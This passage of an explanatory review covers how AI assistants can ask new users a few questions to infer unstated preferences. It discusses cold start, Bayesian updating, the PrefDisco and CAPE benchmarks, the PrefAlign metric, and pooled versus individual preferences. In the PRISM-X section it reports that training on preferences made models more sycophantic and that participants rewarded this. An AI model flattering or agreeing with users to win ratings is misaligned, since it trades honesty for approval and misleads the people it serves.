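# Asking a new user a few questions before answering: how language models can infer unstated preferences

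## What it means to ask before answering

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone wants by asking them before acting on their behalf. Designers of recommender systems and decision aids have worked on it for more than twenty years, and it is now relevant to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants run on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to reply to whatever a user types. An assistant usually replies at once, but it could first ask a new user a few questions and fit its reply to the answers. Because questions take up the user's time, asking them has to work better than giving everyone the same good answer.

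*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example of two people who ask an assistant for the best way to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants clinical precision, including the anatomy and evidence-based protocols. The other is a patient with no medical background who wants simple steps in plain language.

Two documents on low back pain show how much the answer for a physical therapist differs from the answer for a patient. *Interventions for the Management of Acute and Chronic Low Back Pain* (George, Fritz and colleagues, 2021) is a 60-page guideline for physical therapists. Each recommendation has a letter grade, and one of those graded A is to use "thrust or nonthrust joint mobilization" for acute pain. *Low Back Pain* (Teyhen and colleagues, 2012) summarizes the 57-page previous edition in a single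 page for patients. Readers learn that most low back pain is not due to a serious problem, and that they should stay active and avoid bed rest. A therapist already knows all of this, while a patient would have to look up what a nonthrust mobilization is before using the guideline.

An assistant could put both versions into one reply. According to *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), chatbots of that time did something similar, writing long responses to hedge against uncertainty about the user. This helps somewhat, but each reader has to find the relevant half, and the extra length makes the reply worse for a reader who wants brevity.

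Neither person is likely to volunteer what they want. The same 2024 paper describes people as often "unable or rationally unwilling" to spell out their goals. The unwillingness makes sense because typing out one's background is work, and in ordinary conversation the other person fills in the gaps. In a sample of 600 real queries, more than 23% were severely underspecified.

Users may be unable to state their preferences. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, point out that people can't introspect perfectly or foresee every case their instructions will have to cover. Some preferences may not exist until a choice comes up. *DimSteer* (2026), a paper on tools for writing with a language model, draws on Slovic's argument that people often construct their preferences from the options in front of them. For example, a writer may realize that a message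 should be warmer only when warmth appears as an option.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) provides some experimental support for this. It compared two ways for people to convey their preferences to an AI, writing a prompt and making choices. As few as two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as their prompt did. Prompts fell short largely because people had difficulty putting their preferences into words. Subjects also misjudged which method worked better and often picked the less accurate one.

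A few questions could recover much of what the two people left out. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) lists typical ones, such as how detailed the answer should be, whether to include scientific studies, and whether the explanation should be technical or high-level. Each question concerns one criterion, a dimension along which an answer can vary, such as detail, rigor, brevity or the use of examples. A preference profile is the set of criteria a user cares about for a given task, with the level wanted on each and, in some versions, a weight for its importance. The therapist's profile might contain high rigor and a lot of anatomical detail, but nothing about tone.

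In the data that Bose and colleagues used, a task has 20 to 30 criteria, and a simulated user cares about two to four of them on average. An assistant that picked its questions at random would mostly hear that the user doesn't mind. It also can't ask about every criterion, because it has a question budget, a limit on how many questions it may ask before answering. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) set the budget at five in *PrefDisco*, a benchmark (a standard test) for this skill, on the grounds that people have limited attention for such exchanges. Bose and colleagues kept that number.

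With both users who ask about back pain, the assistant faces a cold start, meaning it has no history that bears on the user's preferences for this task. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) explains that before a user's first choice, a recommender system can rely only on its prior, its starting assumption about what the user is likely to want, so a poor prior leads to poor early recommendations.

A cold start usually involves a new user, but it can also happen with someone who has years of saved conversations. A model that has often helped someone with tax returns can infer little from that about how they want a diagnosis explained. Preferences can also change while the subject stays the same. Li and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks the same medical question twice. She wants technical terms when she is studying for an exam, because she has to learn them, but plain words when she is having a medical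 emergency herself.

How often this happens is less certain. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) separates behavioral preferences, such as tone and reasoning style, from topical ones, such as interests and opinions, and describes the behavioral ones as often stable across tasks. If so, an assistant with a long history with a user would already know some of that user's preferences when starting a new kind of task. PrefDisco can't test this because it assumes that preferences vary from task to task. Li and colleagues drew a separate profile for every pairing of a simulated person with a problem. They based the assumption on psychological research which found that people prioritize different things in different contexts.

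### Missing facts and unstated preferences

An assistant can have two reasons to ask a question. Sometimes the request lacks a fact, such as which city the user wants a forecast for or which file to edit, and the assistant would otherwise have to guess at the task. At other times the task is clear, but the best way to handle it depends on the user's preferences. The questions discussed here are about those preferences.

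The back-pain question involves both a missing fact and a preference. For acute pain, Teyhen and colleagues suggest manual therapy or exercises that restore motion, and for chronic pain, exercises for fitness and endurance. The answer to "How long have you had it?" is therefore a fact that changes which treatment is right. The answer to "Do you want the evidence or only the steps?" is a preference that affects only the explanation. One rough test is to imagine that all the facts are known and every candidate answer is correct. If two users would still choose different answers, they differ in preference.

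Several groups make this distinction. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, has one theme for noticing and requesting missing clinical details and another for fitting the language to a layperson or a professional (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). *Let Me Clarify* (2026) likewise separates resolving a factual query from uncovering unstated preferences. Much of the research on clarifying questions concerns factual queries. For example, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models can often recognize an ambiguous question when told to judge whether it is ambiguous, but rarely ask for clarification when told to answer it.

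Both kinds of gap are common. Malaviya and colleagues had a language model label 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use for testing, allowing more than one label per query. The model labeled about 18% as lacking essential information, 2% as ambiguous, and 76% as open-ended, meaning that many different detailed answers would do. The last figure is an upper limit on the share of queries where preferences matter, since a user may be happy with any of the valid answers.

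Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people add when they revise a query. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes reports, then compared the first and last versions of each revised query. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained something new. Among those 176, the first version had lacked scope (a period, a place or a population) in 45%, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer, such as its format or the comparisons it should make, in 33%. The study covers only three people and excludes queries that nobody revised. Still, a third is a substantial share for preferences, which the literature on clarification mostly leaves aside.

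A missing fact is not always easy to tell apart from an unstated preference. Li, Tamkin and colleagues mention a user who enjoys reading articles about tennis. This person might follow the professional circuit or might want a better serve, and that gap could equally be called a missing fact or a preference. In practice, some gaps are easier to notice than others. "Edit the file" is obviously incomplete, but the back-pain question seems complete, so an assistant will see a reason to ask only if it has some idea of how the people who send that question differ.

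### From film ratings to interviews

The problem is older than language models. Many recommender systems use "collaborative filtering", which compares a person's ratings with other people's and suggests what similar people liked, but a new user has no ratings to compare. In 2002 Rashid, Albert and colleagues studied this "new user problem" in *Getting to Know You*, using MovieLens, a film recommendation site that required newcomers to rate some films first. Choosing the films was difficult because a useful question is one that people can answer and on which they disagree. The paper's examples are that a food recommender gains little by asking about vanilla ice cream, because nearly everyone likes it, and a travel recommender gains little by asking about Burkina Faso, because hardly anyone has been there.

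In one study, researchers tried several ways of choosing films for 351 new users to rate over ten days. Users saw pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten. Those who finished needed 1.9 pages on average when the site showed the most popular films, and 7.0 under the old, mostly random selection. Forty-nine people gave up. Popular films were quick to rate, but each rating gave the system less information. In simulations on older data, a strategy that considered both popularity and how much raters disagreed gave somewhat more accurate predictions for the same number of films shown.

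That trade between effort and accuracy has stayed with the field. GroupLens' *Onboarding New Users in Recommender Systems* describes a later MovieLens sign-up that required 15 ratings and took over five minutes, which put some people off before they reached the home page. Its replacement let newcomers choose among groups of films. It took less than half the time and lost a little accuracy. Microsoft's advice to designers is to keep such sessions short, to make them optional if possible, and to "use sparingly". (The phrase "cold start" had a slightly different meaning in some early work: Schein, Popescul and Pennock, in *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, applied it to new items that nobody had yet rated.)

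Also in 2002, Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* gave a general theory of this trade-off by treating elicitation as a sequential decision problem. At each step the system either asks another question, which adds some burden, or stops and makes a decision, whose quality depends on what the user really wants. On this view, a system can usually decide well without full knowledge of the user, so it can skip any question whose answer would barely change the outcome. It also has to judge questions as part of a sequence, because a question that is useless alone may be worth asking if it makes a later one useful.

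Designers of systems that question users long had to write the possible questions in advance. In 2023, Li, Tamkin and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write its own questions. In a study, 388 participants spent five minutes either being interviewed by the model or describing their preferences in another way. A model then predicted their decisions on new cases, such as which articles they would read and when they thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The interviews were often more informative than prompts that participants wrote themselves, and participants reported less effort.

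In all of this work the system used the answers to predict a choice or a judgment. The 2025 and 2026 studies address a looser question, how an assistant should reason through a problem and write up the result. Li and colleagues built PrefDisco from existing test problems in mathematics, science and social reasoning that have known right answers. Each simulated person wants the solution explained in a different way. Bose and colleagues' method, CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), learns from other people's profiles which preferences tend to go together, then uses a new user's few answers to predict the rest of their profile. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), the user picks between two answers to each question in a single session, and the system infers from the picks whether that person prefers, say, proofs or worked examples.

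### Updating on an answer, and learning from a score

CAPE depends on Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives. As an invented example, suppose that of every 100 people who ask about back pain, 20 want a technical answer and 80 want a plain one. The assistant asks whether to include references to studies, and 70% of the technical readers (14 people) and 10% of the plain readers (8 people) say yes. A new user who says yes therefore belongs to a group of 22, of whom 14 want a technical answer. The probability that this user wants one rises from 20% (the prior) to 14/22, or about 64% (the posterior). A no would have lowered it to about 8%. The posterior becomes the prior for the next question. One reply can also change several estimates. If technical readers usually want the muscles named as well, a yes about references makes it more likely that the user wants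 this too, even though the assistant never asked. Boutilier's version of the calculation allows for users who sometimes give the wrong reply, so it treats no single reply as certain.

In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. To train a questioner this way, researchers let a language model hold a whole conversation with a simulated user. A second model then writes the final answer, and a judge scores how well it fits the user's hidden profile. The five questions in a conversation share that one score. If four of them revealed nothing useful and the fifth found something the user cared about, the score doesn't identify which question helped. The training procedure can work that out only by comparing many conversations, and with 15 criteria to choose from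 and five questions to ask, there are 360,360 different sequences.

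## The problem stated formally, and how success is scored

A Markov decision process models an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state and the agent's reward. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent can't see the state and has to infer it from clues. A POMDP suits elicitation because the assistant can't see the user's preferences.

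Boutilier applied the model to systems that pick from a fixed list of decisions. The first version of the CAPE paper, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models*, applies it to written answers. It has these parts:

- The state is the user's preference profile, written m\*. It is a set of pairs, each with a criterion and the value the user wants on it, such as (rigor, 5). It stays hidden and doesn't change during the conversation.
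- An action is a choice of which criterion to ask about, from a list C(x) of criteria for the task x. The assistant can't ask about the same criterion twice.
- An observation is the user's reply, which gives a value for that criterion. One possible value is indifference.
- The history H is everything asked and answered so far. If the physical therapist with the back-pain question has answered two questions, it might be {(rigor, 5), (humor, no preference)}.
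- The horizon T is the number of questions, in other words the question budget.
- A policy π is a rule that takes the history and returns the next question.

After T questions, the assistant turns the history into a predicted profile, m̂. The solver, a language model that stays the same whatever the policy, then writes an answer y from the task and m̂. A single reward arrives at this point, a score called PrefAlign for how well y fits the true profile m\*. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected score:

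maximize over π: E[ PrefAlign(y, m\*) ]

The expectation E averages over tasks, the users who might bring each task, and the conversations the policy could lead to. Each answer's score depends only on how well it fits the user who receives it, so an assistant that gives everyone the same answer loses points wherever users' preferences differ. But because the objective is an average, a policy can serve a small group badly and still score well overall.

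Unlike Boutilier's formulation, this one assumes the user always replies with their true preference. It also doesn't penalize the assistant for asking questions, up to a fixed limit, so the assistant has no reason to stop after two questions even if it has already learned all it needs.

### Asking freely, or choosing from a list

In PrefDisco, Li and colleagues define the profile and the actions differently. Their profile gives each criterion a value and a weight, and the weights add up to 1. These are separate because two patients may both have a preference about medical jargon, but only one of them may care much about it.

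At each turn the model can either ask or answer, so it has to judge when it knows enough. It receives no list of criteria, so it has to work out what might vary between users and word its own questions. The limit is five turns, and the instructions allow one or two questions per turn, so a model could in principle ask ten.

CAPE narrows the task. It receives a list of criteria, asks about exactly five of them, and then predicts a value for every criterion on the list. If there are 15 criteria, it predicts ten of them without direct evidence.

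A model can do badly on PrefDisco because it asked about the wrong things, stopped too early, or couldn't tailor its answer to a profile it had correctly inferred. In CAPE, only the questions and the prediction vary, so the cause of a difference in results is much easier to find. But a good result on CAPE doesn't show that a system could come up with the criteria itself. Bose and colleagues leave that and free-form questions to future work.

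### Few criteria matter to any one user

Of the 20 to 30 criteria for a task, CAPE uses only the 15 most relevant. Suppose that these include all of the two to four that a user typically cares about, and that the assistant picks its five questions at random. Each criterion then has a one-in-three chance of coming up, so the expected number of useful questions is a third of the number of criteria the user cares about:

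| Criteria the user cares about | Expected number found by five random questions | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 43% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 26% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 15% |

If a user had three such criteria, the assistant would find all of them only about 2% of the time. If it had to pick from 25 criteria instead of 15, it would find 0.6 of the three on average with five random questions, and would miss all of them half the time. A miss still reveals that the user has no preference on that criterion, but this gives the solver nothing to act on.

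This scarcity results partly from how Bose and colleagues prepared the data. They dropped every criterion that appeared in 10% or more of the tasks, to focus on task-specific preferences, and every criterion that three or fewer users held. The original PrefDisco profiles are much fuller. For example, the profile of Le Thi Lan, a simulated 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi, has 23 weighted criteria for a single algebra problem. Some of them, such as explanation depth, language simplicity and preferred format, recur in the profiles of very different people with very different problems. The 10% filter presumably removed criteria like these, which are among the first things a real assistant would want to ask about.

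The fuller profiles spread the weight over many criteria, so a few questions cover less of it. Lan's weights are importance ratings of 1 to 5, each divided by their total of 92, so no criterion can weigh more than 5/92, or about 0.054. If an assistant asked about five of her most important criteria, one at a time, it would cover only 27% of the total weight. Most of a good score would have to come from guessing her other preferences, whereas in CAPE's data the assistant has to find the few criteria that count.

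### How PrefDisco builds a test case

Li and colleagues take 100 problems from each of ten existing benchmarks, which cover mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME), logic, science, medicine, general knowledge, and common-sense and social reasoning. They pair each problem with ten simulated people from a pool of 100, which makes 1,000 scenarios per benchmark and 10,000 in all.

Language models generate nearly everything else. For each call, the researchers picked at random among GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, so that the habits of one model wouldn't dominate. The steps are:

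1. A model writes a persona, with an age, a job, a family, hobbies, areas of expertise and scores on the "Big Five" personality traits.
2. Given the persona and a problem, a model proposes criteria. Two or three concern skills that the problem needs, such as familiarity with basic algebra. The rest are personal, and the prompt encourages the model to derive them from the person's life.
3. A model sets a value and an importance rating for each criterion. It also sees the preferences this persona had on earlier problems, with an instruction to stay consistent where the criteria are similar.
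4. A model writes a rubric for each criterion, which describes what a poor, a middling and an excellent match would look like for this particular user.

The second step makes the profiles rather literal. For example, because Lan arranges flowers and gardens on her balcony, she wants "gardening growth analogies" at level 5 in the solution to a problem about how many students at a school party like to dance. It isn't obvious that a real florist would want this, though some people might enjoy it.

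Three computer science graduate students checked one part of this construction, the labeling of criteria as relevant or irrelevant. They looked at 20 scenarios, two from each benchmark. For each scenario, the construction process had marked ten candidate criteria as relevant and ten as irrelevant. The students judged whether each criterion was relevant for personalizing a response to that task, which gave 400 yes-or-no labels per student. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463, where 0 means people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 means they always agree.

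Li and colleagues also report that the annotators' average accuracy against their own majority vote was 61.5%. This can't be right as described, because when three people answer yes or no, at least two are always in the majority, so the average can't fall below 66.7%. A kappa of 0.463 would imply an average of about 87% if yes and no were equally common. The 61.5% may instead be how often the majority vote matched the labels assigned during construction, which would be only somewhat above the 50% expected from random guessing.

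Either way, the check covers whether the criteria are relevant to the tasks. It doesn't cover whether a persona would plausibly hold the preferences in its profile, whether the simulated users reply as people do, or whether the judge scores as people would. Bose and colleagues cite PrefDisco's human evaluation as support for the user simulation and the judge as well, but the check Li and colleagues describe doesn't support either.

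### The passive user

Another language model plays the user. Li and colleagues instruct it to be "passive and economical", to give the smallest factual answer, and to state a preference only when asked about it directly. When a model asked Lan whether she wanted to go through the solution step by step or just get guidance on the approach, she answered only "Step by step." She didn't mention pictures or flowers, though both had high values in her profile.

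Bose and colleagues use a similar prompt but add a rule for questions about something outside the user's profile. The user must either say that they have no strong preference or leave the choice to the assistant, and must not invent a preference.

The reason for using such a user is experimental control. With a talkative user, an assistant could do well by asking "Anything else I should know?" and the score would depend largely on the user. With a passive one, whatever the assistant learns comes from its own questions. The passive user is a harder partner than many people would be, because it never volunteers anything. It is also easier in a way, because it knows its own preferences exactly, always answers and never contradicts itself. (How far real users resemble it is a separate question, which needs evidence from real users.)

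### PrefAlign

Once the model has written its final answer, a judge model scores it on each criterion in the user's profile. PrefAlign is the weighted average of those scores:

PrefAlign(y, m\*) = Σ w_c · g_c(y, v_c)

Here w_c is the weight of criterion c, v_c is the value the user wants for it, and g_c is the judge's score for how well the answer y matches that value. Scores range from 0 to 5 in the formal definition but from 1 to 5 in PrefDisco's rubrics. In both projects, GPT-4.1 is the judge and scores one criterion at a time.

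The judge scores how well an answer matches the user's preferences, so a higher level of some trait doesn't necessarily earn a higher score. If a user wants terminology at level 2, meaning simple language, an answer full of precise technical terms scores low on that criterion, however good it is otherwise.

PrefAlign also leaves out whether the answer is correct. Li and colleagues measure accuracy separately and count a response as successful only if it is both correct and well matched. The separation matters, as one of their examples shows. The problem says that Remy took a test again to see if they could do even better, and asks which of three options describes Remy. The user is Tomoko, a factory inspector who likes rigor and precise definitions. Gemini 1.5 Flash first replied, without asking anything, that none of the options fit. This was wrong by the answer key, but it was careful and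 systematic, and it scored 3.71 out of 5 on PrefAlign. The answer after two questions scored 3.24. (The example also contains a slip. Li and colleagues mark that second answer correct, but it picks option C and the key says B.)

### The share of the oracle gain

A raw PrefAlign score is hard to interpret alone. A score of 4.0 might be a great improvement on what the model would have written anyway, or no improvement at all. Both projects therefore compare three answers. The generic answer uses no information about the user, the elicited answer comes after the questions, and the oracle answer comes from a model that has the complete true profile. The share of the oracle gain is

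100 × (elicited − generic) / (oracle − generic)

A method scores 0% if asking questions changed nothing, 100% if it worked as well as having the user's full profile, and less than 0% if it left the user worse off.

As an invented example, suppose the physical therapist cares about two criteria, rigor with a weight of 0.7 and anatomical detail with a weight of 0.3.

| | Weight | Generic answer | Elicited answer | Oracle answer |
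|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigor | 0.7 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Anatomical detail | 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| PrefAlign | | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The generic answer scores 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.3, and the other two scores are calculated the same way. Asking questions gained 0.7 points out of a possible 1.4, or 50% of the oracle gain. The oracle answer scores below 5 because the solver didn't get the anatomical detail quite right, even with the full profile. A share of 100% therefore means the answer is as good as this solver can produce, which may be some way from perfect.

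Dividing by the gap between the oracle and generic scores is a problem when the gap is small. Lan's three answers, all from Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 2.82 (generic), 2.56 (elicited) and 4.06 (oracle). Asking lowered her score by 0.26 points against a gap of 1.24, which gives −21%. Tomoko's answers scored 3.71, 3.24 and 3.96. She lost 0.47 points, not quite twice as many, but her gap was only 0.25, so her share is −188%. If her oracle answer had scored 3.72, the same loss would have given −4,700%. If the oracle answer scores below the generic one, the sign flips and a loss looks like a gain.

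Small gaps also magnify the judge's errors. Lan's case seems to contain such an error. Her generic and elicited answers use nearly the same algebra, and neither mentions anything outside the school party, yet the judge gave the generic answer a 1 and the elicited answer a 3 for both real-world connection and practical application. Those two differences add 0.17 points to the elicited answer's score. Because Lan's gap is 1.24, this moves her share by 14 percentage points, from −35% to −21%. An error of the same size would move Tomoko's share by about 70 points, since her gap is only 0.25. A few cases like hers could dominate an average of individual users' percentages, so it is much safer to average the raw scores over many users first and then divide.

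Percentages from the two projects are also not comparable, because they are measured against different standards. In PrefDisco, each model asks the questions and writes all three answers, so its gain from asking is measured against its own gain with the full profile. For example, two models might both score 3.0 with generic answers. The first uses preferences poorly and scores 3.5 with the full profile and 3.4 after asking, which is 80% of the possible gain. The second scores 4.5 with the full profile and 3.9 after asking, which is 60%. The second model gives users better answers after asking, despite its lower percentage.

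Bose and colleagues avoid this by giving every method the same solver, GPT-4.1. All their methods then share one generic score and one oracle score on each benchmark, so a higher percentage does mean a better raw score. It's harder to tell how much better, because they don't report those two scores, but the results do allow an upper bound. On the medical benchmark, CAPE's share is 77.4% and its raw score is 4.44. The maximum score is 5, so the gap between generic and oracle is at most about 2.5 points. Each percentage point on that benchmark therefore corresponds to at most about 0.025 points on the judge's scale, and a lead of four percentage points over another method is at most about a tenth of a point.

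## Answering for the average user

An assistant that asks no questions still has to assume something about what the user wants. It can give a generic answer, which follows the tendencies it learned in training. It can aim for the average level that other people wanted on each criterion. Or it can guess from what it knows about the person, such as their age or job.

### What each approach assumes

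Even a generic answer reflects other people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect many comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers, train a "reward model" to predict the picks, and train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method fits one reward model to everybody's picks, so it treats disagreement between people as noise. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the term "mythical user" for the person whose preferences such a model represents.

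The result can be poor even on average, because users' picks show which answer they preferred but not by how much. Suppose 60 of 100 users slightly prefer a short answer, which is worth 6 out of 10 to them, while a long one is worth 5. The other 40 badly need the long answer, which is worth 9 to them, while the short one is worth 2. If everyone picks what they prefer, the short answer wins 60% of the comparisons, but the long one has the higher average value, 6.6 against 4.4. *Distortion of AI Alignment* measures this kind of loss as the best possible average divided by the average achieved, which here is 1.5. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), an answer's average value cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons. A common training method instead favors answers with a high Borda count, which is roughly how often an answer beats the alternatives.

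A population average uses more information, because it averages the level each person wanted on each criterion. It assumes that people with the same kind of task want similar things.

Guessing a user's preferences from demographics assumes, perhaps wrongly, that preferences differ between groups but not much within them. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which is about predicting survey answers, cites earlier findings that describing a person to a model helps less when people's judgments diverge. If that carries over to preferences about answers, a persona would help least where people differ most, which is also where answering for the average user fails. The guess also depends on how the model learns who the user is. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), the effect on a model's answers depended on whether the model was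 given an explicit label, a name or a conversation history.

A confident guess can also look like personalization when it isn't. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge model's rating of how personalized the answers were rose from 0.81 to 1.78. Their benchmark avoids this problem by assigning preferences at random. People who write enthusiastically might want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in the next, so stereotypes don't help on average. A system could still learn the pattern from 4,000 other simulated users. The best system in the main test saw two conversations per user and achieved about 58% of the gain from knowing the preference outright.

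### When an average fits

Suppose half the users with a given task want detail at level 5 and half want it at level 1. An answer aimed at the average would have detail at level 3, which none of them want. The judge that Bose and colleagues used gives 5 for a perfect match, 3 for a partial match and 1 for a complete mismatch, so this answer would score about 3 with everyone. A very detailed answer would also average 3, because it would score 5 with one half and 1 with the other. Asking each user one question about detail could raise the average score to 5.

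Now suppose 80% want level 4, 10% want level 3 and 10% want level 5. The mean is 4, which is what most users want. If an answer that misses by one level loses one point, answering at level 4 scores 4.8 on average, and asking the same question first raises the average by only 0.2 points. So the value of asking about a criterion depends heavily on how much users differ on it. With only the mean, an assistant can't distinguish the first situation from one like this.

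### How well the average does

Bose and colleagues included a population-average method in their tests of CAPE. Users answered no questions, and the solver based each response on other users' mean preferences. The table shows the percentage of the oracle gain that each method achieved.

| Method | Questions | MedQA (medicine) | AIME (mathematics) | SocialIQA (social reasoning) | CommonsenseQA | Mean |
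|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained questioner | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Trained questioner | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

CAPE scored about 5 points higher than answering for the average user, which is roughly a fifth of the improvement still possible over that baseline. On MedQA, CAPE's lead amounts to at most about a tenth of a point on the judge's scale. Answering for the average user beat the trained questioner, a language model that learned to ask questions through reinforcement learning, on three of the four benchmarks.

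The strongest case for not asking is that a developer with such an average could immediately give new users most of the benefit of a full profile. Five questions would take up every user's time for an improvement that many might not notice. Bose and colleagues write that one-size-fits-all approaches "do not work", because an answer for the mean user fails people who are far from the mean, but the average does better in their own results than this suggests.

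The generic answer still scores 0% by definition, so these results don't support using it. The average came from other users' complete profiles, which means that in practice many people would have to state their preferences so that later users didn't have to. The average was also specific to the task, because it covered the criteria on that task's list. For example, one criterion for a psychiatric case about a girl who has trouble making friends is whether the answer groups her symptoms into recognizable patterns. An assistant without such a list would have no defined criteria to average. The averages do seem to carry over to new problems, since Bose and colleagues trained on 80% of the problems and tested on the rest.

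One likely reason the average did so well is that it supplies a level for every criterion, so it always includes the few that a user cares about. Both questioners had instructions to report only preferences they had evidence for, which would limit them to about five. If this explanation is right, the trained questioner might have beaten the average by using average levels for the criteria it left blank. The scoring also rewards coverage, because an answer loses no points directly for adjusting ten other things that aren't in the user's profile, though a real reader might find such an answer cluttered.

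The simulated users may also have been too much alike. Language models wrote their profiles, and if the models gave most users who held a criterion a similar level on it, the mean would fit nearly everyone. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play each participant in an experiment with real people, and found that the simulated users were far more alike than the real ones. That was a different simulation, so it is only weak evidence about this one.

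The mean score also doesn't show how many users answers meant for the average user serve badly. Everyone might get about 75.5%, or 80% of users might get 90% and the rest 17.5%. Bose and colleagues give margins of error of one or two points, but these describe variation between repeated trials, not between users.

### Pooled and individual preferences in real people

Kirk and colleagues compared pooled and individual preferences in 530 people who had rated answers in 2023 for PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and various models. Two years later, each of the 530 talked to four models without knowing which was which. One was a generic Llama model. A second was the same model after training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and a third had also learned from the participant's own ratings. The fourth received no extra training, but its instructions described the participant's demographics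 and sometimes summarized their preferences.

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the individually trained model 5.78 points above the generic one, and the model trained on pooled ratings 4.33 points above the generic one. Training on pooled ratings therefore produced three-quarters of the gain. Individual training added about 1.5 points, although PRISM contains about 46 ratings per person. When participants ranked the models instead, the difference between the individually trained model and the pooled one was too small to distinguish from chance.

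The model given the description of the user scored 3.61 points lower than the generic one. Much of this gap was due to length. Its first replies averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the generic model and about 355 for the two trained models, and people tended to choose longer replies. Training on preferences also made the models more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter and agree), and participants rewarded that, so the ratings need to be read with some care.

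Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reached a similar result when they used the original PRISM ratings to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A simple pooled model, fitted to everyone's ratings, was right 65.8% of the time. Adding demographics and experience with AI lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. The most useful personal information was what people had written about their other conversations, such as requests for shorter answers, but it added only 0.13 points, compared with 1.11 points from a better pooled model.

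People differed most clearly in how much they rewarded length. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, a somewhat longer answer would please most people but annoy the about 9% whose weight is below zero, meaning that they prefer shorter answers. The answers were already short, with a median of 57 words.

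The ratings weren't enough to identify those people. The median participant had six conversations, and weights estimated from half of a person's conversations barely correlated with weights estimated from the other half. A direct question might do better, since people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even in later conversations. Chen and colleagues suggest testing questions about length and other concrete properties, but neither study did so. Both relied mainly on what people had said or rated on other occasions, so their small gains don't show how much an assistant could learn by asking about the task at hand.

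### The case for individual preferences

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that pooling people's preferences is wrong in principle. If 60% of the people who compare answers like directness and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on their comparisons will be direct with everyone. If three unrelated criteria each split 60/40, only about 22% of users would be in the majority on all three. The people who supply the comparisons are also disproportionately Western, educated and English-speaking, so some groups will be in the minority more often than others.

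Gârbacea limits the argument to matters such as style, length, format and level of expertise, and says factual accuracy and safety should be the same for everyone. Gârbacea also cites Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. The theorem serves only as motivation, since Gârbacea acknowledges that its formal conditions don't transfer directly to this kind of training.

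Some evidence suggests that people disagree a great deal about which models answer better. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied 115 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. For each user, the researchers ranked 20 models from that user's votes alone and compared the result with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.43 when they computed the rankings with Elo ratings, a method from chess, and only 0.04 when they used the Bradley-Terry model, another standard method.

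Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users, but noise probably explains part of the result. Users needed only 25 votes to qualify, which is two or three comparisons per model when spread over 20 models. Rankings based on so few comparisons would differ between users even if everyone had the same taste. The same votes also produce such different correlations that it is hard to put much weight on either figure.

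The main practical objection to tailoring is that pooled answers are good enough, while tailoring requires users to answer questions or rate answers, and developers to collect and store the results. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users can't know what they are missing, because they have never seen a tailored answer. But the participants in PRISM-X did see tailored answers, and rated them only 1.5 points above those from pooled training. Gârbacea's reply about computation is stronger, since one existing system can run thousands of small user-specific additions to a model on a single graphics processor. CAPE doesn't need these additions, because it passes the predicted profile to the solver as text.

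Gârbacea also calls personalization a "genuine Pareto improvement", meaning that people with minority preferences gain and nobody loses. This is true only if the assistant gets people's preferences right and answering its questions takes them little effort. Gârbacea supports the claim with gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text. But LaMP measures how closely a model reproduces a user's own writing, as Spohn and colleagues point out, so those gains don't show how much users benefit from answers that suit them.

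An assistant can also combine the two approaches, as CAPE does. When a new user's replies reveal little, CAPE's predictions stay close to the average.

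## Predicting the preferences that were never asked about

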